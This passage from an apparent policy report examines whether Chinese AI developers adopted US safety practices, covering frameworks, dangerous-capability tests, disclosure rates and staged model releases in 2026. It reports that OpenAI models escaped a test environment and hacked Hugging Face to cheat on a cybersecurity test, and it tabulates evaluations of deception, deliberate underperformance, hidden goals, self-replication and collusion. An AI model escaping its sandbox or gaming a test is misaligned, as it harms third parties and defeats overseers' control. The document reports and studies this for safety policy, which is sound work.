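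This is learning in the political scientists' sense, since the start-ups would be drawing a conclusion from American evidence. Simmons and colleagues point out that learning does not guarantee a correct conclusion. The argument has two weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic could have withdrawn their models at the first sign of trouble, but developers cannot withdraw open weights once they are released. The time available to observe American models before open-weight models catch up is also getting shorter. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier.

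Chinese developers could also learn from American accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. If a Chinese developer tightened its own test environments and cited this incident, that would be clear evidence that it had learned from an American failure rather than from an American promise.

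### Universities and intermediaries

Universities do much of the AI safety work in China that nonprofits do in the United States. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where presentations displayed the logos of the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Palisade Research and Redwood Research, and of the British institute. Speakers said they hoped to resemble Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI.

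The speakers said whom they wanted to be like, which is about as open a statement of emulation as one could expect. It also supplies the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, since students trained in these methods may later work for AI companies. Chinese output rose from a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, citing a database kept by Concordia AI.

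Labenz thinks that ideas have mostly moved from West to East, but that much of the convergence would have happened anyway, because researchers in both countries are building the same technology and meeting the same problems. "West" is also broader than the United States, since two of the organisations the Tsinghua speakers admired are British.

Concordia AI is the most visible go-between. Its regular English briefings on Chinese AI safety mainly carry information out of China, but its events bring Chinese and foreign experts together. The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the Chinese government, all appeared at its forum at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

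Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which scores 47 models on capability and safety in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It publishes the results in Chinese and English, and according to Labenz, the mostly Chinese open-weight models do worse than the mostly American closed ones. A Chinese company that runs no dangerous-capability evaluations may find that Concordia AI has already run some on its model and published the score, which gives the company a reason to care about the tests even if it wouldn't have chosen them.

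### International reports and forums

Through international bodies, Chinese experts can take up foreign ideas without following an American company. Three Chinese scientists helped oversee the first *International AI Safety Report*, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. A Chinese developer can cite such a report as a shared scientific document rather than a rival's policy.

The best-documented case is CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews. In November 2023, Chinese representatives attended the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark led several Chinese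 panellists to express enthusiasm for an institute of their own. After months of rumour and rivalry between Chinese institutions, CnAISDA appeared at a side event of the Paris summit.

Singer and colleagues see the Chinese association as proof that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. But China adopted only part of the model. The British and American institutes test frontier models for biological and cyber risks, while the Chinese association mainly represents China abroad and runs no such tests itself, though some of its member institutions do. Meyer and Rowan described a similar pattern, in which organisations share a formal structure but not the work. China's choice of a network over a new agency also had closer precedents in Canada, France and India than in the United States.

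Foreign influence may also have been weaker than the sequence of events suggests. Chinese scientists had been discussing catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and a 2021 science ministry document called for AI to remain under human control at all times, two years before Anthropic published its first framework. The foreign summits may mostly have given an argument and a platform to people who were already worried.

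Simmons and colleagues raise the same difficulty with the American-trained economists who brought free-market policies to Latin America. Governments there may have sent students to the University of Chicago because they already favoured such policies. A Chinese team that studies METR may likewise have decided to take agent safety seriously before looking for a method. METR would still have shaped how the team did the work, but not its decision to do it.

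### Customers abroad

Chinese developers want foreign users. After the spring visit, an anonymous source told The Beijing News that exchanges like it could help Chinese models spread overseas, and hoped companies like Apple and Walmart would adopt the models. Uren reports that Zixuan Li, Zhipu's director of product, has said the company has to be open for now if people are to use its models. Foreign reputation also matters inside the laboratories. One researcher told the spring visitors that they relied on Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis to judge new models, because Chinese benchmarks weren't considered reliable.

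For a safety practice to spread this way, foreign buyers have to ask for it. A bank or a hospital might want to see a system card before it signs a contract. But the evaluators that the researcher mentioned are better known for assessing what models can do than how safe they are, and some foreign buyers favour weaker safeguards. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack with leading closed models, their safeguards interfered because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Uren adds that open Chinese models are cheaper and customers can run them on their own hardware. A developer that listened to such customers would have little reason to copy American restrictions.

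Reported behaviour also doesn't clearly fit the prediction that exporters adopt first. Labenz's impression was that large, established companies did more safety work than the start-ups, which were racing to catch up. One of his explanations is that the large companies have more to lose if they displease the Chinese government, which would make the pressure domestic. The difference he describes also runs against the pattern in American cities, where smaller cities were more inclined to imitate.

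### The distillation dispute

In late July 2026, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of running "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer acquire some of the stronger model's abilities cheaply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, were possible responses.

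Observers disagree about how much Moonshot gained from distillation. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who has little motive to excuse a Chinese rival, didn't think it could explain the performance of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. The researcher Nathan Lambert, one of the spring visitors, also thinks the importance of distillation is overstated. Uren still thought Washington would almost certainly blacklist some Chinese companies.

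The dispute could damage several routes. A blacklisted developer would have fewer American customers to reassure, and American researchers would have reason to avoid its staff. American developers that fear distillation have a motive to restrict access to their models and reveal less about how those models work. In China, the accusations could strengthen a suspicion that AI safety is a Western scheme to slow the country down. Labenz heard about this suspicion, but never from anyone who held it.

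The threats don't add coercion as a new route, because under the test that Simmons and colleagues set, the US government would have to want Chinese companies to adopt the safety practice in question. Its complaint is about stolen technology, and Moonshot could not settle it by publishing a safety framework.

Closed access is an imperfect barrier. The technicians who used Claude Code found a way around it, and large-scale distillation would also require access to American models. But using a model teaches a developer only how it responds. A user can discover that Claude refuses a request about pathogens, but not which test results led Anthropic to add the safeguard or who approved the release.

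Official contacts have continued despite the dispute. Concordia AI reported the launch of a China–US dialogue on AI in May 2026, and in October it discussed what would follow from a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. By the end of that month China had AI export controls of its own, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

### The limits of what outsiders can see

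A company can copy only the parts of a practice it can see, and the five American practices differ greatly in how much outsiders can see. Anyone can read a safety framework or a system card in full and reuse its headings, definitions and thresholds.

Outsiders can see only part of how US developers evaluate their models. METR and others publish methods, but releasing a detailed test for biological weapons is dangerous because the questions and answers could help an attacker. Developers could also train their models on a published test, which would make the scores meaningless. The Seoul commitments allow for such secrecy. The American and British institutes arrange their tests with companies based in their own countries, so Chinese developers don't learn about the tests by taking part either.

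Internal decisions are the hardest to observe. Outsiders know that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but much less about how its staff chose the first partners or what evidence would have persuaded them to widen access sooner. People can pass on some of this unwritten knowledge when they change jobs or work together, and the Tsinghua hub plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers. But this route is slower than downloading a document and becomes harder as relations worsen.

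Chinese practice should therefore resemble American practice most in its documents and least in its internal procedures, even if a company wanted to copy everything. Decoupling predicts the same pattern for a company that wanted only to appear safe. Practices that are easy to see but missing can help separate the two explanations. Secrecy may explain why a Chinese developer doesn't run an American-style biological test, but it can't explain why the December 2024 commitments lack thresholds, because CAICT knew the Seoul text.

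## Have Chinese developers followed their promises with frameworks and published tests?

If Chinese developers were copying US practice, safety frameworks should be among the first signs, because the American ones are published online. China has had such a framework since July 2025, but its lead author is the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, not one of the nine leading developers.

### The Shanghai framework

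The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the 2025 World AI Conference. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It is a guideline that no company has to follow.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* on AI45Lab's website divides the risks into four domains. Misuse means malicious people exploit a model to do harm. Loss of control means a model operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgement, for example in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than social and economic institutions can adapt.

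In the framework, red lines mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is getting close to one. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). To decide where a model stands relative to these lines, a developer looks at where people will use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would enable that harm.

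The answer puts the model in one of three zones. A developer can release a green model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. The lack of such a stopping point was the largest gap in the 17 companies' commitments of December 2024. The Shanghai framework filled it within seven months, though only as advice.

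Foreign influence is easier to establish here than in the commitments, because the lab's researchers acknowledged it. The coloured lines come from the "45-degree law" that the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, presented in 2024. It holds that safety should improve in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper behind the idea, presents the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" existing frameworks, and names Anthropic's responsible scaling policies as an example.

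The recommended tests also come from abroad. Zhang and colleagues mention two sets of biology questions by American researchers, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. The lab used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, for some of its own tests.

Concordia AI reports that by July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was citing the 45-degree law as a leading domestic example of thinking on frontier safety. Its inventors had described the idea as an extension of Anthropic's policy, and it now had a Chinese name and official approval. This fits Singer's argument about the value of Chinese roots.

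### What the lab found

The lab published test results together with the framework. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models in seven areas:

| Area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and refusal to share it | The lab could not rule out that most models were yellow |
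| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to pursue the assigned goal while secretly working towards another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
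| Collusion | Working with other AI agents to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. But newer models tended to get lower safety scores than older ones on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

These are dangerous-capability evaluations in the American sense. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that the lab had moved closer to American and British evaluators in the risks it studied and the methods it used. Chinese institutions had previously done little work on risks such as deception or weapons proliferation.

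The results are less informative about Chinese companies. Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the lab tested nothing from the other seven leading developers. The models were also already available, so no result could have delayed a release. On the four-step scale of adoption, the lab has reached documents and tests, but the industry had not asked it to take those steps on its behalf.

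*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) presents version 1.5 of the tests, which covers five risk areas instead of seven. The lab and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of the framework itself in July.

### The missing company frameworks

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised in the Seoul pledges to publish their own frameworks by February 2025. In autumn 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledges.

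AI Frontiers also called compliance patchy around the world, and METR's list of twelve published frameworks supports this. Of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul text, including those that joined late, eight are missing from the list, and only three of those eight are Chinese. But some companies outside the United States did publish frameworks, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. Being outside Silicon Valley therefore does not explain why the Chinese signatories failed to publish theirs.

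DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two large Chinese companies that had not signed at Seoul, were in the same position. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight developers and lists "No safety framework publicly found" for three of them. Those three must be Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, because the other five are American companies on METR's list.

The clearest step since then came from Zhipu in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Shanghai framework to open-weight models. Three of its eight contributors work for Zhipu and five for Concordia AI.

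They keep the red and yellow lines but argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Once the weights are public, the developer's main remaining safeguard is the model's safety training, which an attacker can undo with a small number of harmful examples. One skilled person can then publish the altered version for everyone else.

Developers should therefore test the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced attacker could make, as well as the version they plan to publish. To do this, they attack their own model before release, for example by retraining it for biological or cyber misuse. Tse and colleagues cite an OpenAI study from August 2025 as an example. This borrowing looks like learning, because they took up the technique to solve a problem that Chinese open-weight developers actually have.

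The zones then determine how the developer releases a model. The developer can publish a green model's weights openly. It restricts or stages the release of a yellow model, perhaps by giving access only to approved researchers or through its own servers. It suspends the release of a red model.

This document is more useful to Chinese companies than most American frameworks, which usually assume that the developer keeps control of the model. However, it leaves an important risk, loss of control, off its list on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of publishing weights, but a developer that used only this document could miss a danger that the Seoul signatories and the Shanghai authors both took seriously. The document is, however, presented as a companion to the wider framework.

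It is doubtful that Zhipu has now kept its Seoul promise. The document appeared 21 months after the deadline. It recommends what developers in general should do, but does not commit Zhipu to applying the thresholds to its own models. It does cite, as a practical example, the company's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Zhipu is much closer to having a framework than it was in 2025, because it has released a model in stages and helped to write down the reasons for doing so.

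### What the domestic pledge has produced

The Chinese commitments are harder to check because they don't require a framework or published test results. Outsiders can see what a signatory says publicly, but not how thoroughly it tests its models.

In March 2025 CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carried out the commitments, and by July a new website summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about what any individual company did, so a reader can learn that signatories test their models but not which company tested which model for what.

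There are a few signs of organisational change. In October 2026, a Concordia AI brief reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, whose cloud business had signed the commitments nearly two years earlier. The company may already have had a safety team, so the new department does not prove that it had been neglecting its promise, or that the pledge led to the change.

### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

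The broadest evidence on published tests comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm. It reviewed 857 models that the nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the figures from Reuters:

- For 31 releases, or 3.6%, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model.
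- For nine of those releases, or 1.1% of the total, the result was available at or before launch.
- For 813 releases it found no safety disclosure at all.

That leaves 13 releases with some disclosure but no result that belonged clearly to one model.

The nine published at or before launch matter most, because a system card helps customers and outside experts when they are deciding whether to trust a new model. With open weights, later results also come too late to prevent misuse. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights in January 2025, but its peer-reviewed paper on the model didn't appear in *Nature* until that September. Tse and colleagues cite the paper for its warning that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around a model's safeguards.

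But the 3.6% figure makes the record look worse than it is. Nine companies produced 857 releases in less than six years, an average of about 95 each. No company makes that many frontier models in that time, so the total must include many small, specialised or slightly updated versions, for which even a careful developer might not write a separate safety report. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 series alone includes models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

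As a rough estimate, if only one release in ten was a major model and all 31 published results were for major models, about 36% of major models would have a result, ten times the reported figure. Only about 10% would have had one by launch. Even on these generous assumptions, most major Chinese models came out without published safety results.

The figure is also lower because the count starts more than two years before Anthropic's first framework, when there was little US practice to copy. The share for releases after the domestic pledge of December 2024 would be a better test of whether companies kept their promises.

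The figure of 31 may also overstate how many releases had published dangerous-capability evaluations, because SemiAnalysis counted safety evaluations in general. A company can test whether its chatbot produces insults or political errors without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

Developers that publish no test results may still have run tests, as China Economic Review points out. DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyber offence without publishing the findings, according to Zhang and colleagues. Chinese law also requires safety assessments for public chatbots, so many of the 813 releases were probably tested, with only regulators seeing the results. Those tests would mainly have covered content.

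The reported figures show that Chinese developers publish little, but they cover no American companies, so they can't show how much less Chinese developers publish than their American competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish system cards with their main models. But a count with the same rules would also include Google's and Meta's many small open models and every company's minor updates, so the American share would fall well short of 100%.

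### How much of the lead is American?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) makes that comparison for a smaller group of companies. It found a substantial gap between the top three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the next tier, which consists of two American companies, xAI and Meta, and three Chinese ones, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. All five had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, frameworks and whistleblowing arrangements, though the institute saw promising steps at some of them.

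This supports a common reply to criticism of Chinese developers, which is that a few companies, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, account for most of the US lead. The reply is largely right about overall performance if Google DeepMind is included. A buyer cannot assume that a model's developer is careful just because the model is American.

xAI and Meta had both published frameworks by the end of 2025, but the Chinese developers ranked near them had not. xAI's framework has clear weaknesses, such as the lack of a formal process for identifying risks. But it covers both malicious use and loss of control, and it sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic misuse in terms of expected deaths and economic damage. Outsiders can hold xAI to those thresholds, whereas DeepSeek had given them nothing similar.

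Meta had not caught up with the best American practice either, although it competes with OpenAI for the same staff and both companies signed the White House pledge. If that practice spreads slowly even within the United States, politics, language or different values need not explain its slow spread to China. Some of the delay may reflect how little pressure any developer feels to match the leaders.

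The leading companies' safety practices are also changing. Besides the retreat from pause pledges, the institute criticised Anthropic because its most recent round of risk assessment did not test how much a model helps human participants with dangerous tasks. A shrinking gap could therefore mean that Chinese companies have improved or that American ones have become less careful.

Concordia AI's risk monitor evaluates models instead of company policies. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, after a new version of the platform launched, the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends cover American and Chinese models together, so they can't show that Chinese safeguards in particular improved. They did make disclosure more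 important in 2026, because when a developer publishes less, its users depend more on outside testers to notice that its newest model has become dangerous.

### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT is China's most regular official tester. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated, with new results every quarter. The organisers of SuperCLUE-Safety, another benchmark, had not updated it for about a year and a half. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images with attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* reports that CAICT was testing AI agents by the second quarter of 2026.

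One round of tests, in July 2025, came close to an American-style evaluation. CAICT graded 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. Zhang and colleagues report that the remaining two were high-risk. They describe the same number of models from the same companies, and call them code generators.

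One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. OpenAI asks a very similar question about novices and biological weapons. So the idea of measuring how much a model helps novices had reached CAICT, even though the 2024 commitments do not mention it.

However, CAICT anonymises most of its results. The public knows that two models were high-risk but not which two, so customers can't avoid them and competitors can't advertise better scores. Anonymity may persuade more companies to take part, and CAICT can still warn a developer privately. But anonymity also removes most of the public pressure that makes third-party evaluation effective in the United States, where the Future of Life Institute names and ranks the companies it examines.

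Official testing will probably grow. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building another state-led benchmark by July 2026. It was meant to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. These problems matter to users, but they are not among the severe harms that safety frameworks cover.

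### Why Chinese developers publish so little

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around that year's World AI Conference, offers three explanations. Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Several people said that US restrictions on computing power leave Chinese companies with fewer resources for testing. Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and content.

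The compliance explanation fits the evidence best. A company that tests its model to satisfy a regulator has no reason to publish a report once the regulator approves, especially about dangers the regulator didn't ask about. This would explain why SemiAnalysis found very little public disclosure in China, where the law requires testing before launch.

Zhang and colleagues argue, as Ng does, that regulators could extend the existing tests, which focus on content, to catastrophic risks. That change could improve Chinese developers' safety practices faster than any American example, because the companies would already know how to comply.

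The argument that Chinese developers lack the computing power for safety testing deserves more suspicion, because the people who make it want the US to relax its export controls. It has some merit. Testing whether an agent can carry out a long cyberattack means running it many times, and Chinese engineers also lose time adapting their models to domestic chips. But a shortage of chips can't explain why DeepSeek did not publish results that it reportedly already had. It also doesn't explain the lack of a framework, since writing one takes a few knowledgeable people and a decision by management. Still, if the argument is even partly right, US export controls are working against whatever the US safety example achieves.

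A lack of expertise is a weaker explanation now than in 2023, because the Shanghai AI Lab has since shown that a Chinese institution can run and publish a wide range of tests. A developer that wanted help could find it in Beijing or Shanghai.

### How far this is decoupling

The Seoul pledge is the strongest example of decoupling, in which a company makes a promise and carries on as before. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI gained the reputational benefit of signing an international commitment, but eight months after the deadline none of them had done what it required. CAICT's 43 generic practices also look like decoupling, because they let companies appear to comply without revealing anything outsiders could check.

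The description fits the wider industry less well. Most of China's leading developers had not published a framework by the end of 2025. A company that only wanted to look safe would have published an impressive one, since that takes little effort and the promises can be vague. Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed a domestic text that didn't commit them to publishing a framework or results, so they broke no promise by publishing neither. They may have broken their promise to test thoroughly, but there isn't enough public information to tell.

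Some evidence suggests the reverse of decoupling, in which developers do safety work without publishing it. Examples are DeepSeek's unpublished tests and the internal safety framework that a developer described to foreign visitors in the spring of 2026. A count of published documents would miss both, and in such a count a company that does unpublished safety work would look the same as one that does none.

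## Did the Chinese model releases of late 2026 copy US release practice?

Outsiders can't check unpublished safety work, but they can see when a company releases a model, to whom and in what form. Between August and the end of November 2026, five of the nine leading Chinese developers each took visible precautions with one of its strongest models. That was a quick change for an industry in which only 3.6% of releases had a published safety result. The change began four months after an American company restricted one of its models.

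### The American precedent

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. A model that finds unknown software flaws helps both the people who maintain the software and those who attack it, so Anthropic gave selected defenders access first through Project Glasswing.

Anthropic never published the weights, so it could monitor how partners used the model and withdraw access if it had to. In June it released a separate model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

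*China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes how fear of Mythos led the White House to set up what amounts to a licensing regime for frontier models. A Chinese company that studied American practice that summer would have seen the government starting to expect a precaution that had been voluntary.

ChinaTalk outlined three scenarios for the release of the first Chinese model with similar abilities. In one, called "Glasswing with Chinese Characteristics", ministries would get the model first, then trusted companies, then consumers. Two contributors thought this was the most likely outcome. A third thought an unrestricted release was equally likely, and a fourth expected the government to keep the model to itself.

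### GLM-5.3: partners first, weights two weeks later

Four weeks later, on 14 August, Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

*GLM-5.3*, an analysis in the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes Zhipu's plan for releasing the model. Selected security partners would first evaluate it in controlled settings. Zhipu would then broaden access, including through an API that lets other companies build on the model. It would publish the weights once "the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations" were complete.

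The concern was justified. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Zhipu, working with two universities and several Chinese security firms, also used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 real flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. But *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) notes that the model remained well behind Mythos on two tests of turning flaws into attacks.

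Axios reports that Zhipu had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Zhipu then delayed releasing the weights because the model had become better at this.

Zhipu uses a classifier to screen requests on its own servers and monitors the model's reasoning there for signs of an attack. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans open-source projects for flaws and helps their maintainers fix them. Like the company behind Glasswing, Zhipu gave defenders early access, searched widely used software for flaws, and cited hacking ability as its reason for restricting access.

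ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5*, quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier Chinese developer "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". The delayed release is the first Chinese case of conduct, the top step on the four-step scale of adoption.

But the delay cost Zhipu little revenue. Subscribers to its coding service could use GLM-5.3 from launch day, as both Interconnects and Inferential Gap report, so "partners first" applied only to part of the release. The delay may even have earned Zhipu some revenue, because for two weeks anyone who wanted the model had to rent it from Zhipu. Anthropic gave up far more when it kept Mythos Preview off the market.

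A two-week delay was also close to normal. In July, Moonshot waited 11 days between offering Kimi K3 on its own service and publishing the weights, which Inferential Gap attributes to technical preparation. By that comparison, Zhipu's safety review added three days. Interconnects estimates that Zhipu usually takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, GLM-5.3 may have reached the public sooner after training than an ordinary American model does, even with the delay.

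Zhipu also chose a more restrictive licence than before. According to the *AI Model Release Tracker*, it had released its previous model, GLM-5.2, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A stricter licence can deter companies that fear a lawsuit, but it will not stop a criminal who has downloaded the model from misusing it.

Zhipu eventually released GLM-5.3's weights, but it never held back a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash. It released Flash with its weights on 27 August, 13 days into the review, and confirmed that people had already been testing it anonymously under the name Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The Flash release would be consistent with a policy of matching caution to danger if Flash is much less capable at hacking than GLM-5.3. Otherwise, it undercuts the reason for holding back the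 larger model.

### What Zhipu's co-founder had read

The best evidence that Zhipu had an American example in mind is a letter that its co-founder Tang Jie sent to staff on 11 July, a month before the release. Tang wrote that the world's leading models were having their "full public release delayed because of risk considerations", and argued that safety research must therefore advance alongside capability. He didn't name Anthropic, but Mythos was by then the best-known case of such a delay. ChinaTalk reports that in June he had also told Elon Musk that China would have a model to match Mythos before the end of the year.

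Inferential Gap, which translated parts of the letter, concludes that American AI leaders have heavily shaped Tang's thinking on safety. Tang promised around 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah pioneered that field. Tang also used the term "superalignment", which OpenAI popularised for the problem of making AI systems much smarter than people act as people intend.

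Investors were also an audience for the letter, which followed a volatile week for Zhipu's shares and came as the company raised about $4 billion. They might like to hear that a risky technology is in responsible hands. Zhipu's record also gives reason for doubt. Its stock-market prospectus mentions that it signed the Seoul pledge, but an accountability tracker found no evidence that it had acted on any of the pledge's five main areas by the February 2025 deadline. The GLM-5.3 release is stronger evidence than the letter because Zhipu acted, though it explained the action by the model's own risks and did not cite a foreign precedent.

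Imitation alone doesn't easily explain the timing of Zhipu's response. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 22 June, apparently without any special scrutiny, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos more than two months earlier. By August, Zhipu had a model that was much better at hacking, scoring more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from real vulnerabilities. Tang's letter suggests that Zhipu took the form of its response from abroad, but the new model's ability probably determined when it responded.

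### Kimi K3.1 Pro: less hacking ability, open to all

By contrast, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and simulated training tasks while keeping its general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

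Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not had this treatment. On its internal test of finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, which means K3.1 Pro failed twice as often (19.0% against 9.5%). K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but did not reverse it.

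Under Glasswing, Anthropic left Mythos Preview's abilities intact and restricted who could use them. Moonshot reduced its own model's abilities and released it to everyone, so its release resembles Glasswing only in purpose. It is closer to the release of Fable 5, in which Anthropic gave the public a version with limits on dangerous uses. But Fable's limits depend on Anthropic running the model, and Moonshot needed a precaution that would remain in place after people downloaded the model.

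Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest thing to a public threshold in any of the five cases, but it depends on what other models can do. Moonshot can publish as long as some other model is better at hacking, even if that model is a closed American one that only approved defenders can use. Each American advance therefore raises the limit on what Moonshot allows itself to release. The reasoning resembles Meta's when it released Llama, and it has the same weakness, since nobody can recall published weights.

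Moonshot was an unlikely company to adopt training data filtering. It had not signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024, and technicians there had told foreign visitors in the spring that safety research was overrated. It released its new model a week after China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. The proposal is very unlikely to have caused the filtering, because a developer has to choose its training data long before launch, although Moonshot may have known earlier what regulators were thinking. AsiaOne's account of the company's announcement mentions no American example.

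### Hy4: Tencent's 81-page system card

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. It limited the model's cybersecurity training to "defensive" content and filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, adds that Tencent also wanted to reduce the risk of harmful biological research. Moonshot had announced much the same method eleven days earlier, so Tencent's nearest example may have been Chinese. Security researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab had also worked on the tests of GLM-5.3 in the summer.

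The system card resembles US practice more closely than the rest of the release does. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, reports that the card is 81 pages long and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had published before. In December 2024 Tencent had promised to test its models and disclose their limitations, but the Chinese commitments did not include outside testing. Tencent therefore went beyond its own pledge and did something American companies had promised the White House in 2023.

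Tencent's disclosures for Hy4 match the usual contents of an American card unevenly:

| Element | US practice | Tencent's disclosures for Hy4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores and known limitations | Detailed scores for office work, finance, coding and games, with error rates |
| Severe risks | Tests for biological, cyber and other dangers | Evaluations of frontier risks |
| Outside testers | Independent groups test some models | Independent third parties carried out evaluations |
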